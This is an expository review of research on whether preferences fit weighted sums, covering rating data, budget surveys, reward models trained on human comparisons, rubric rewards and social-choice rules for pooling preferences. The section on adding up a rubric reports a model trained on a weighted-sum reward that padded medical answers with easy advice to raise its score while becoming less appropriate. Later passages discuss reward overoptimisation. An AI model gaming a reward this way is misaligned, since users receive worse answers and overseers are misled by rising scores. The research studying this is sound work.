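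The nonlinearity is real, since the differences in total error are statistically significant in all four sets of reviews, and two other flexible methods also had less reducible error than the linear regression. For all travellers, the reducible error was 0.014 for a neural network constrained in the same way and 0.023 for a set of boosted decision trees. The fitted function mostly shows diminishing returns. With the other ratings held at three stars, raising service from one star to two makes a large difference, but raising service, location or value from four to five makes almost none.

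Kitch and Shah reasonably suggest that a linear regression may be enough for predicting noisy ratings, and that the flexible method is more useful for finding out what travellers care about. But some of the noise in these data comes from differences in taste rather than carelessness. The same function is used for everyone, so it treats differences between the preferences of a light sleeper and those of a guest who mostly wants a good location as noise.

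### Scores in peer review

Reviewers for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, score each paper from 1 to 4 on soundness, presentation and contribution, and give it an overall rating. Kitch and Shah analysed 75,859 reviews of 19,494 papers submitted to the 2026 conference, which used even numbers from 0 to 10 for the overall rating. Their method had the lowest held-out error when they did not penalise departures from a linear function, and the highest when they forced the function to be linear.

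An extra point on one criterion raises the overall rating by about 0.4 when the other two scores are 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 when they are 3 or 4. Kitch and Shah conclude that reviewers do not combine the criteria by a weighted sum.

That is true of the ratings, but a weighted sum might still rank the papers correctly. Suppose a reviewer adds up the three scores and then converts the total into a rating on a curve that gets steeper towards the top. An extra point would raise the rating of a strong paper more than that of a weak one, as in the data, but the plain total would still rank the papers exactly as the reviewer does. Similarly, a curve that flattens towards the top could produce the diminishing returns in the hotel ratings without changing the hotels' order.

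The error in predicted ratings is therefore a stricter test of linearity than concordance. To test the ordering separately, one could fit linear weights using only the order of the ratings, as Han's maximum rank correlation estimator does, and count how many more pairs of papers the flexible function orders correctly.

The gains were small in earlier years. For 2025, with 46,748 reviews, the squared error fell from 1.280 to 1.257, or 1.8%. It fell by 1.8% for 2023 and 4.5% for 2024. None of these differences was statistically significant. Only about 2% to 6% of the linear model's error was reducible.

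The differences between reviewers are much larger. In the 2026 data, the median gap between a reviewer's overall rating and the pooled function's prediction from the same three scores is 0.8 points, and the gap exceeds 3 points in 1% of reviews. Kitch and Shah simulated a conference that accepts the 29% of papers with the highest average ratings. Replacing every overall rating with the pooled prediction changed the decision for 16% of papers. Some of those reviewers may have had good reasons that the three scores don't capture, so differences in how people weigh the criteria may not explain all of the gaps.

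The flexible method had no advantage on a smaller data set, where both methods had a squared error of 0.893. In this data set, 374 people made 3,850 evaluations of robotic arm designs from a NASA competition, scoring feasibility, novelty and overall quality from 1 to 7. People with expertise in both robotics and aerospace seemed more consistent with one another, with an estimated noise level of 0.41 compared with 0.85 for everyone. But that group supplied only 89 evaluations, and there are 49 possible combinations of feasibility and novelty scores, so the flexible function could have fitted much of their noise.

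### Dividing a public budget

The least favourable results come from *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, which surveyed members of an internet panel in one country. Participants first divided a budget among several issues, such as defence, education and health, in the way they thought best. They then repeatedly chose between two budgets that both differed from this ideal.

A weighted sum of the amounts can't describe these preferences. Since the total is fixed, it would always recommend giving as much as possible to the issue with the largest weight. The most common ideal for three issues was 40% for one and 30% for each of the others. The researchers therefore tested five formulas that score a budget by how close it is to the person's ideal:

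- $\ell_1$ adds up the differences on all issues, ignoring their signs.
- $\ell_2$ is the ordinary straight-line distance, so large differences count for more.
- Leontief takes the issue that gets the smallest fraction of its ideal amount.
- KL divergence, from information theory, compares the two sets of proportions.
- Cosine similarity uses the angle between the two budgets as vectors.

Three of these measures, $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and KL divergence, are closely related to a linear utility because they rank budgets by adding up a separate term for each issue. They are additive utilities, and their formulas fix the curves and weights in advance. None of the measures, including these three, is a linear utility of the amounts.

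Each poll compared two formulas using ten pairs of budgets that the formulas ranked in opposite orders. For example, someone whose ideal budget is (40, 30, 30) might choose between (55, 35, 10) and (20, 15, 65). The first is closer to the ideal in total, with differences that add up to 40 instead of 70. The Leontief formula ranks the second higher because every issue gets at least half of its ideal amount, while the third issue gets only a third of its ideal amount in the first budget.

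In the ten polls with four issues, *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* found that 296 of 708 sets of answers, or 41.8%, matched one of the two formulas on all ten pairs. The other 58.2% matched neither. Each formula appeared in four polls, and adding up the results gives:

| Formula | Sets of answers in its polls | Full matches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 323 | 110 | 34% |
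| $\ell_2$ | 250 | 65 | 26% |
| KL divergence | 254 | 64 | 25% |
| $\ell_1$ | 334 | 36 | 11% |
| Leontief | 255 | 21 | 8% |

The paper describes cosine similarity and KL divergence as the most successful and the other three as much worse, but by these counts $\ell_2$ did as well as KL divergence.

Matching all ten answers is a strict test. On average, the better of the two formulas agreed with 83% of a person's answers. Answering by coin flip would give 62% rather than 50%, because one picks the better formula after seeing the answers. The researchers chose pairs on which the formulas disagree, so agreement on ordinary pairs of budgets would probably be higher.

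Mistakes explain some of the failures but not all of them. If everyone followed one of the two formulas but made mistakes on 10% of answers, about 35% of people would match their formula on all ten pairs, close to the actual 42%. But only 7% would match the better-fitting formula on seven or fewer pairs, compared with 34% in the polls. A large minority therefore seem to have followed some other rule, or none.

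The study didn't repeat any questions, so it can't be used to estimate a noise ceiling directly, but one poll provides indirect evidence. Participants chose between two three-issue budgets, one of which was at least as close to the ideal as the other on every issue, without overshooting. This is much like dominance, yet participants chose the closer budget only 94% of the time, even after the researchers removed the 37% of responses that failed an attention check. An error rate of about 6% on such easy questions suggests that the ceiling on hard ones is lower.

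Other polls examined why the formulas fail. Only 8 of 73 participants consistently treated the same deviations alike on different issues, and only 3 of 61 consistently treated increases and cuts alike. Only 12 of 65 participants made choices that fit a formula with a separate weight for each issue, and none of 65 fit a formula that instead had one weight for increases and another for cuts.

The answers were not random, though. In that last poll, the researchers offered changes of four sizes on each of three issues. As the changes grew, 35 of the 65 participants switched their preferred type of change at most once on each issue, as someone with thresholds would. If participants had answered at random, about one in eight would have done so.

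The researchers did not test a formula with separate weights for increases and cuts on each issue, because they did not know how to test one using comparisons. Such a formula would still be additive, so although the polls rule out several simple additive utilities for most participants, a more general one might still fit.

### Stated rules and predicted choices

The kidney and budget results seem to conflict, since a linear model predicts nine in ten choices in the kidney study, while most people in the budget polls match neither formula. Much of the difference comes from how the studies judge whether a model fits. If a model predicts 90% of a person's choices and its errors are independent, it gets ten in a row right only 35% of the time. By the budget polls' standard, the linear kidney models would probably fail for most participants too.

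People can describe their thresholds accurately in interviews and still make choices that a weighted sum predicts well, as the older research on clinicians suggests. Suppose patients are equally likely to have zero, one or two dependants, and a person cares only whether a patient has any. Counting dependants gives the same result as this person's rule, except when one patient has one dependant and the other has two. That happens in two of every nine pairs, and even then the count changes the predicted choice only if the other attributes nearly balance.

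The thresholds would matter more for unusual patients. A linear model fitted to patients with up to two dependants would keep adding credit for a fifth or sixth, while a person who applies a threshold would not. None of these studies tests its linear model on options outside the range it was fitted to, where people's stated reasons would probably be most useful.

Average accuracy also hides differences between people. An average gain of one point in a kidney experiment, for example, could mean that everyone's preferences are slightly nonlinear, or that one person in ten gains ten points and the rest gain nothing. These differences are difficult to measure. In the earlier version of the heart study, accuracy had a standard deviation of 13.9 points across participants, but with only ten test questions each, chance alone would produce about 12, so the real differences may have a standard deviation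 of only about 7 points.

Distinguishing a linear model from a curved one requires many answers from each person. Suppose the two models disagree on 6% of someone's choices, and the curved one is right on two-thirds of those. The curved model is then two percentage points more accurate, and an analyst would need about 600 random held-out comparisons to distinguish that lead from chance. If the analyst asks only about pairs on which the models disagree, as the budget polls did, about 35 are enough. The analyst could then tell which model describes the person better, but would still need a separate random sample to estimate how often either one is right.

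## Reward models learned from human comparisons

Developers often train reward models on hundreds of thousands of comparisons, so scarce data is less of a problem than in studies of individual people. But the options are pieces of text, which have no given list of attributes. Even if everyone who compared them had the same preferences, the model would have to learn features whose weighted sum fits those preferences.

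### Linear in what?

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, write a reward model as

$$r(x,y)=w\cdot\phi(x,y),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $\phi$ is the network's internal description of the two, and $w$ holds the weights of a final linear layer. The description has 2,048 numbers in the language model Gemma-2B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. The score is exactly linear in these features, but it can be far from linear in anything a person could name. One feature might approximate the weaker of an answer's accuracy and clarity, for example.

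By Cover's count, 4,096 free weights can fit any pattern of answers to 4,096 comparisons in general position, and half of all possible patterns for 8,192. Luo and colleagues used 550,000 comparisons, so the number of weights alone would not guarantee a good fit. A good fit would still be evidence about the features, not about whether people add up attributes.

Researchers can check how a trained reward model's scores relate to named attributes. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label dialogues for 19 features, such as harmlessness and eloquence, and regressed an open reward model's scores on the labels. After training on these dialogues, the model scored harmless text 2.09 points higher than other text, other things equal, on a scale from −8.5 to 6.2. Before that training, it had scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than other text.

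After that training, the reward model still disagreed with people on 26% of the comparisons. Some of these disagreements may be due to errors in the data. The language model that did the labelling agreed with people on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ordered correctly both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both times.

Luo and colleagues instead looked for meaningful directions among the features. They subtracted each rejected answer's features from the chosen answer's, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these differences vary most. Each direction can serve as a set of weights, and they tested the first 100 on comparisons about particular qualities. With Gemma-2B features, the best direction correctly predicted 96% of comparisons about humour, against 69% for a single trained set of weights.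 For scientific rigour, both correctly predicted 88%.

Picking the best of 100 on the test items inflates the method's measured accuracy, but this can't explain the result for humour. On 80 comparisons, the best of 100 random guessers would get only about 64% right.

Principal component analysis finds directions in which answers differ. Apart from a correction for the average difference, it would find the same directions whatever people had preferred, because swapping the chosen and rejected answers only reverses the sign of their difference, and the method ignores signs. People's choices then determine which directions count and whether each counts for or against an answer. The Gemma-2B features also came from a model already trained on human preferences, which may be why the first direction predicted choices about as well as the trained weights.

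### Scores with labels

The reward model ArmoRM scores each answer on 19 named attributes, including helpfulness, safety and verbosity, and adds up the scores using weights that a second network chooses for each prompt. The result is linear in the scores for any one prompt, but it is not a single linear utility across prompts because the relative weights change.

An audit tested how well each of 19 scores predicts people's choices by itself. On 800 pairs from a general set of comparisons, only the readability score reached the audit's threshold of 65% accuracy. The safety score was 52% accurate and the helpfulness score 43%. On a benchmark whose pairs each test a particular skill, 17 scores reached the threshold, and the safety score was 85% accurate. The verbosity score was 39% accurate on the general set but 95% accurate on pairs that differed mainly in verbosity.

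The labels could be right despite the poor results on the general set. A single attribute in a weighted sum needn't predict the overall choice. The set also mixes comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about harmlessness, where people can prefer a refusal even though it is less helpful.

A more serious problem is that the scores are closely correlated, at 0.94 for helpfulness and correctness. On about 200 pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, the helpfulness score was right 67% of the time and the safety score 71%. That difference is too small to show that safety predicts better, but the helpfulness score should have been clearly more accurate on these pairs. When attributes are this closely correlated, quite different weights give similar rankings, so the weights are weak evidence of why an answer scored well.

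### Adding up a rubric

A rubric is a checklist for judging answers to a prompt, with criteria such as "tells the user to seek emergency care". *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to turn a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, a language model judges each criterion separately and the reward is a weighted sum of the verdicts. In implicit aggregation, the model reads the whole checklist and gives one score.

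*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes summing or averaging as the default way to combine scores on separate criteria, but notes that equally weighted criteria may not count equally. If meeting one criterion raises the judge's score by 0.8 and meeting another raises it by 0.2, the first counts four times as much.

The choice of weights makes little difference when the verdicts on the criteria are fixed. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, kept the criteria and verdicts the same but changed the weights, or combined related criteria first. The share of correctly ordered pairs stayed between 71.3% and 73.3%. This is another flat maximum, though the test did not include vetoes.

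The method of combining criteria matters much more when an AI system trains on the reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an experiment that trained a small language model on medical questions with several versions of the reward. The experiment measured "coverage", the model's score on detailed rubrics like those used in training, and "appropriateness", its score on physician-written criteria not used in training.

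| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. The reward for meeting each criterion was fixed, regardless of difficulty, so the model could make up for a missed diagnosis by adding easy advice. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", it wrote a 10,900-character response that failed both of the physicians' criteria.

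The incentive existed before training. Editing the untrained model's answers to mention an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

If a group of yes-or-no criteria counts only when all of them are met, the group's score is the minimum of its criteria's scores. The reward is then a weighted sum of these group scores. Meeting one more criterion raises the reward only if the rest of its group is also met, so meeting easy criteria in isolation is worth less.

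This is good evidence that the form of a reward can matter even when the criteria are the same. However, all the trained models in the table were less appropriate than the untrained one, and language models did the judging. The effect varies by subject. In science, regrouping the same criteria recovered little of the loss, and in writing, the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points.

### What comparisons reveal about the weights

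*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* examines how many comparisons an analyst needs to predict a person's new choices, and how many to recover the weights, if the person's preferences are linear in known features.

If the person makes no mistakes, the analyst can correctly predict all but a share $\varepsilon$ of new pairs after a number of comparisons roughly proportional to the number of features divided by $\varepsilon$. If the person does make mistakes, the number needed can grow exponentially with $1/\varepsilon$ when the analyst receives only pairs of nearly equal options, which people order almost at random under the Bradley-Terry model. It grows far more slowly when the pairs are well spread out and near-ties are rare.

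The weights may be impossible to recover even from perfect answers. If every question compares D (10, 10) with A, B or C, anyone with positive weights always picks D, so the answers don't show which attribute matters more.

Noise can help identify the weights if the analyst knows how the chance of a mistake depends on the score gap. D beats A by 1 on the first attribute and 8 on the second. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 picks D over A 95.7% of the time, and someone with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 does so 99.7% of the time, so the analyst can infer the weights from the frequency of mistakes. With enough variety among the pairs, the error in the estimated weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. But this inference depends on the noise model. A person who misclicks on 4% of questions would appear to give the first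 attribute a weight of about 0.7, whatever their real weights are.

An analyst who chooses the questions needs far fewer of them. With two attributes, earlier answers leave a range of possible weights, and the analyst can ask about two options that would tie at the middle of that range. Each error-free answer then halves the range, so ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. With $m$ features, the number of questions needed grows in proportion to $m\log(\sqrt m/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the permitted error in the weights. If the person makes mistakes, the analyst can repeat each question and take the majority answer, though near-ties need many repeats.

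This method requires options with almost any desired combination of features, which is hard to arrange when the features are thousands of numbers inside a network. It also can't detect that preferences aren't linear, because it includes only questions that earlier answers leave open. The person who judges options by their weaker attribute prefers A to C, which implies a weight above 0.467 on the first attribute. A and B tie at a weight of 0.286, so a linear model would already predict that the person prefers A to B. The analyst would therefore not ask, and would never learn that the person prefers B. A few random questions, like the ten at the end of the heart-transplant study, can reveal such contradictions.

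### Optimising a score that fits most comparisons

The person likes B best, but without D, no non-negative weights give B a strictly higher score than every other option. The weights that order the most pairs correctly, two of three, give A the highest score.

The loss can be much larger when a computer designs the options, because a linear score reaches its highest value at an extreme point of the available range. Suppose an analyst has compared options spread evenly between 0 and 10 on both attributes and uses weights of 0.51 and 0.49, which order about 83% of pairs as this person does. A computer can then divide 20 units between the attributes in any way. It picks (20, 0), which scores 10.2, over the person's preferred (10, 10), which scores 10, so the weaker attribute falls from 10 to 0. Held-out comparisons from the original range would not reveal this error, because none of them included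 an option like (20, 0).

In 2020 Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that optimising a score that omits some of the attributes a person cares about can leave that person worse off than at the start. This can happen when attributes compete for limited resources, because the optimisation can take resources from the omitted ones.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) builds on experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues, who used one reward model in place of human judges and trained a second on its choices. As optimisation against the second model continued, the score from the first model rose and then fell.

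Aouad and colleagues ask how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. If the true rewards of possible answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$, they prove that the average gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons, $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and $K$ caps how far the optimised system may depart from the original. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise this limit. More comparisons raise it slowly. With $p=1$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit set by the data by 37%. In the experiments, the highest true reward followed the predicted $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, though $\log M$ fitted almost as well.

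Rubric rewards can also keep rising after performance on a separate benchmark starts to fall. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), benchmark performance peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the reward score kept rising to 72%.

Errors in a score do harm when optimisation favours the answers that the score overrates, but some errors are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that exceeds the true reward by the same amount for every answer, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

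### Why accuracy is a poor guide to training

Reward models that agree with human comparisons about equally often can produce AI systems of different quality. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of systems trained with it.

Part of the reason is that concordance ignores the size of score gaps. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a reward model that orders every pair correctly can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the AI system is likely to produce. Their lower bound on training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores, so dividing the variance by a thousand multiplies the bound by ten.

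Some errors even speed up training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study which answers become more likely during training. In their simplest case, the system computes the answers' probabilities from numbers called logits, one for each answer. Each logit changes at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward.

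Suppose a system picks A 60% of the time, C 35% and B 5%, and the reward is the value of the option's weaker attribute. The average reward is 1.75, so A's logit rises at 0.15 and B's at 0.11, and A at first gains on B although the person prefers B. If the reward model wrongly gives A a score of 1, the same as C, then A's logit falls and B's rises at 0.14. This reward model has a concordance of 0.83 instead of 1, but it moves the system towards B faster.

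Shang and colleagues also tested measures that weight errors by the harm they do in training. These usually predicted the trained system's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

### Bounding the loss

If a score is never more than $\delta$ from the true utility, the option it ranks first is worth at most $2\delta$ less than the best one, a guarantee that concordance doesn't give. In the worst case, the score is $\delta$ too high for the top-ranked option and $\delta$ too low for the best one.

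*Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (Chambers and Echenique, 2025) derives such limits for gambles. Expected utility requires people to treat a gamble between two gambles like a single gamble with the combined odds. Suppose a person violates this by less than $\varepsilon$, measured as a change in the odds, and meets the other usual conditions. Then, with $d+1$ prizes and utilities scaled from 0 to 1, some expected utility function is within $(d-1)\varepsilon$ of a utility function that represents the person's preferences exactly. For four prizes and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the limit is 0.02, so a person who chooses by that expected utility function loses at most 0.04 in utility.

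These theorems concern linearity in probabilities, not weighted sums of attributes, but the $2\delta$ argument applies to any score. If both attributes lie between 0 and 10, their average minus 2.5, which ranks options the same way as their sum, is always within 2.5 of the weaker attribute. A person who judges options by their weaker attribute therefore loses at most 5 if the choice is made by an equal-weight sum. A loss of 5 is possible because (5, 5) and (10, 0) have the same sum, so either may be chosen. The loss can be larger if attributes fall outside this range. For example, choosing (20, 0) over (10, 10) loses 10.

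### Possible remedies

Adding the gap between the two attributes as a third feature solves the problem completely, because a weighted sum can then reproduce the weaker-attribute rule and choose (10, 10). A neural network may learn a similar feature by itself, but comparisons test features only on the kinds of answers that people have seen. Two networks that agree on those answers may therefore disagree about (20, 0).

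Another option is a function whose only constraint is that it never falls when an attribute rises, like the one Kitch and Shah fit to ratings. If the comparisons cover only levels up to 10, this constraint implies that (20, 0) is at least as good as (10, 0) but doesn't determine whether it beats (10, 10). Unlike the linear model, this approach doesn't rank those two options without evidence, but an optimiser needs some score for (20, 0), and a cautious developer would have to set it low.

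Explicit rules can prevent some failures. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), an answer earns nothing if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. Otherwise, it earns the weighted sum. A similar cut-off at 3 on each attribute would reject A and C and choose B.

The drawback is that many answers may get the same reward, which slows training. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* put all of a rubric's criteria into a single group, all the answers got the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets sampled for training. Appropriateness was as high as with several groups, but coverage was lower.

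Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, measure the strength of people's preferences by asking how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. They prove that no method that uses only the direction of preferences can always identify the best AI system. For example, one system might fix a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while another improves two other answers by 0.2 each. The second system would win more comparisons even though the first is far better.

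Five people gave more than 25,000 such amounts, and said that this took 6% to 10% longer than choosing. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on choices. The test favours the model trained on amounts because it had seen the scale. Also, nobody had to pay the amounts they gave. The amounts could show which errors matter most, but they don't change the form of the utility function.

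In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues try to change how people answer instead of changing the model. Their participants compared short clips of a vehicle that lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching a goal. A clip can be judged by its total points or by how far its moves fell short of the best possible ones. Showing participants the relevant totals for one of these rules, or training them to use it, brought their choices close to that rule. Rewording the question had weaker effects. Training in one of the rules failed to carry over to a new task, possibly because the rule was too tiring to apply.

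Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. In the game, the experimenters set the points, so they knew what people should want, but nobody has such a standard for real values. The paper cites evidence that judgments of AI answers are more like survey responses than observations of stable preferences, which makes it harder to rule out that the training changes what people want.

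People's answers to comparison questions may become misleading. Someone who judges options by their weaker attribute could learn to add the attributes up when answering, and would then pick option A, which has the higher total, over option B, whose weaker attribute scores higher. A weighted sum could match all of those answers and still choose A for a person who would rather have B.

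## When the comparisons come from many people

Developers usually pool many people's answers and fit one reward model to them. Even if a weighted sum perfectly describes each person's preferences, the group's preferences may not fit any weighted sum.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have to agree on a holiday cottage. Cottage P is by the sea, Q has a garden and R has a fireplace, and no cottage has more than one of these attractions. The options are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), where the 1 marks the attraction the cottage has.

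| Person | Weights on sea, garden and fireplace | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3, 2, 1 | P, Q, R |
| Ben | 1, 3, 2 | Q, R, P |
| Cleo | 2, 1, 3 | R, P, Q |

Two of the three people prefer P to Q, two prefer Q to R, and two prefer R to P. The majority's preferences are therefore cyclic, even though no individual's are. Any single ranking agrees with at most five of the nine answers, so no utility function of any form can exceed a concordance of 5/9 with the pooled answers. Yet each person's own weights match all three of that person's answers.

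A cycle like this needs at least three attributes if all the weights are positive. With two attributes, people are indifferent between any two options at no more than one ratio of weights, so the majority always agrees with the person who has the median ratio (if the number of people is odd). For example, if three people put 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 of their weight on the first attribute, the majority ranks the running example's four options D, A, C, B, as the person with 0.5 does.

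### Linear social choice

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, adapt it to reward models under the name linear social choice. In their model, each option has a list of numerical features, and each person ranks the options by a weighted sum of those features. A rule takes everyone's rankings and returns a single ranking, which must also come from a weighted sum. They focus on two requirements:

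- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one option to another, the final ranking must put it higher.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority's preferences form a ranking, and some weighted sum produces it, the rule must return that ranking.

The second requirement needs its proviso because the majority can have a consistent ranking that no weighted sum produces. Suppose each of the three friends now cares mainly about one attraction, with weights of (10, 2, 1), (2, 10, 1) and (2, 1, 10). They find a fourth cottage, S, which scores ¼ on each attraction. Each person gives S 3.25 points, less than their favourite but more than the other two, so S beats every other cottage by two votes to one. But no non-negative weights rank S first, because S gets a quarter of the total weight and at least one of the others gets a third or more. Ge and colleagues use a version with seven options,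 where negative weights don't work either.

Their main negative result is that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the pooled answers violates both requirements. A simplified version of their counterexample has four options and four people:

| Option | Features | Score for three people, weights (1, 2) | Score for the fourth, weights (−1, 0) | Score in the pooled fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | (20, 10) | 40 | −20 | 1.41 |
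| F | (10, 10) | 30 | −10 | 0.85 |
| G | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.006 |
| H | (0, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.003 |

Everyone prefers H to G, three people because they care more about the second feature and the fourth because they dislike the first. But the pooled fit ranks G above H, with weights of 0.055 and 0.030. Three-quarters of the people prefer E to F, which differ only in the first feature, so that feature needs a substantial weight. This weight also explains much of the preference for E and F over G and H, leaving less for the second feature to explain. Putting G and H in the wrong order barely worsens the fit, because their scores are nearly equal.

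Ge and colleagues prove that the same can happen with any convex penalty that never falls as the error grows, which covers most penalties in common use. Maximising concordance avoids the problem in this example, because any positive weights that favour the second feature agree with the majority on every pair. But in general it guarantees only majority consistency. Ge and colleagues found a case with 20 options, seven features and six people in which the weights with the best concordance reverse a preference that all six share.

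Using only the majority's choice on each pair does not solve the problem either. Ge and colleagues construct a set of majority preferences in which one option beats all the others, but no weights can rank it first. Any linear utility function must therefore rank some other option above it. For each of those other options, there is a possible group of people who have exactly these majority preferences but unanimously prefer the option that beats the others. A rule that uses only majority choices produces the same ranking for all of these groups, so for at least one of them it contradicts a preference that everyone shares.

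Their own rule therefore also uses unanimous preferences. It starts from each option's Copeland score, the number of other options it beats by majority, and fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it finds the options that some set of weights can place there without moving the options already ranked or reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the highest Copeland score. The Copeland scores of S, P, Q and R are 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the weights can't be negative, S can't come first, so the rule ranks them P, S, Q, R, which is Ana's ranking.

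This rule satisfies both requirements. It also ranks an option first whenever more than half of the people do. However, two groups that each get the same ranking can get a different one when they merge. The rule also assumes that each person's preferences are exactly linear in the features. If they aren't, there may be no weights that respect every unanimous preference, in which case the rule returns no ranking.

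Allowing curved reward functions can resolve some of these conflicts, but not all. Adding squares and products of the features would fix the example with G and H, because with only four options, the fit could then give each one any score. However, a polynomial is still a weighted sum of a longer list of features, so similar conflicts can return when there are more options. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) reports that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) proved this for polynomials of any fixed degree. Fitting them by minimising a loss can still violate both requirements. If the differences between the compared options point evenly in all directions, the fit respects unanimous preferences, but it can still go against a consistent majority.

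### Slack as a distance from linearity

Nasipuri and colleagues keep the weighted sum but let each option's score deviate from it. The score of option $c$, with features $x_c$, becomes

$$r(c)=w\cdot x_c+\varepsilon_c,$$

where $\varepsilon_c$ is a correction for that option alone, called its slack. Their method has four steps:

1. List every pair of options on which a majority agrees.
2. If these majorities form a cycle, sort the options by how many others beat them, fewest first, and drop the majority preferences that contradict this order. Unanimous preferences always survive this step.
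3. For each remaining preference for $a$ over $b$, require $r(a)-r(b)\ge\eta$, where $\eta$ is a small positive margin. Cap every weight at 1 in size, so that the weights can't simply grow to meet the margin.
4. Find the weights and slacks that meet these conditions with the smallest total slack, $\sum_c|\varepsilon_c|$.

Every condition is linear, so a computer can solve the problem quickly even with many options. The total slack measures how far the group's preferences are from anything the features can express.

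The method also works for a group of one. For the person who judges options by their weaker attribute, and so ranks D, B, A, C, a margin of 1 gives weights of 0.31 and 0.21 and a total slack of 2.13, all of it on B:

| Option | Weighted sum | Slack | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 5.21 | 0 | 5.21 |
| B | 2.08 | 2.13 | 4.21 |
| A | 3.21 | 0 | 3.21 |
| C | 2.21 | 0 | 2.21 |

This shows that a linear utility function of these features undervalues the balanced option, whereas the best linear concordance of 5/6 shows only that any such function gets at least one comparison wrong.

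Slack and concordance can favour different weights, because slack measures the size of the correction and concordance counts the errors. Without the slack, the weights in the table rank the options D, A, C, B and get four of the six comparisons right. Weights that get five right need a slack of just over 2.19. Nasipuri and colleagues give a more extreme example with a single feature, on which four options score −3, −2, −1 and 60. The person ranks them −1, −2, 60, −3 from best to worst. A negative weight gives the smallest slack, 3.03, but gets only two of the six comparisons right. A positive weight gets four right but needs a slack of 4.95, mostly because it puts the option at 60 far above where the person ranks it.

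This matters because a new option has no slack, so a developer can score it only with the weights. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore measure how far the weighted sum alone falls short of the margin for each preference, and minimise the total slack plus $\lambda$ times the total shortfall. A larger $\lambda$ favours weights that fit the preferences without slack. Minimising the exact number of errors instead would require an integer program, which is much harder to solve.

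### Bounds on the slack

The smallest total slack for $m$ options is at most $\eta\lfloor m^2/4\rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down, because one can always reach that total by setting all the weights to zero and spacing the scores $\eta$ apart. For four options and a margin of 1, this limit is 4, and the features in the running example reduce the slack to about half of that. If the margin is at most $1/m^2$, the smallest total can't exceed 1/4 however many options there are.

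Nasipuri and colleagues also construct cases that need slack of at least half the limit, by placing the options so close together that no permitted weights separate them much. When the method also penalises shortfalls, the slack can be larger but never exceeds $(\eta+\Delta\sqrt d)\lfloor m^2/4\rfloor$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\Delta$ is the largest distance between two compared options.

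Zero slack proves that a weighted sum fits, but slack can be positive even when one fits. For instance, positive weights can rank the running example's options D, A, B, C, but if no weight may exceed 1, the smallest gap between neighbouring scores is at most 2.23. A margin of 2 therefore gives zero slack, while a margin of 3 gives positive slack for the same ranking. An analyst who finds positive slack can try a smaller margin or run the exact separation test.

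### Slack on deliberation data

Nasipuri and colleagues tested the method on data from an experiment in which people in groups of five each ranked four AI-written statements about a topic under discussion. They sampled 500 topics and represented each statement as 768 numbers from a language model. A linear Bradley-Terry fit reversed 17.51% of the majority preferences, including unanimous ones, while the method with the shortfall penalty reversed 1.39%. Of the unanimous preferences alone, the linear fit reversed 2.24% and the method with the penalty reversed 0.44%.

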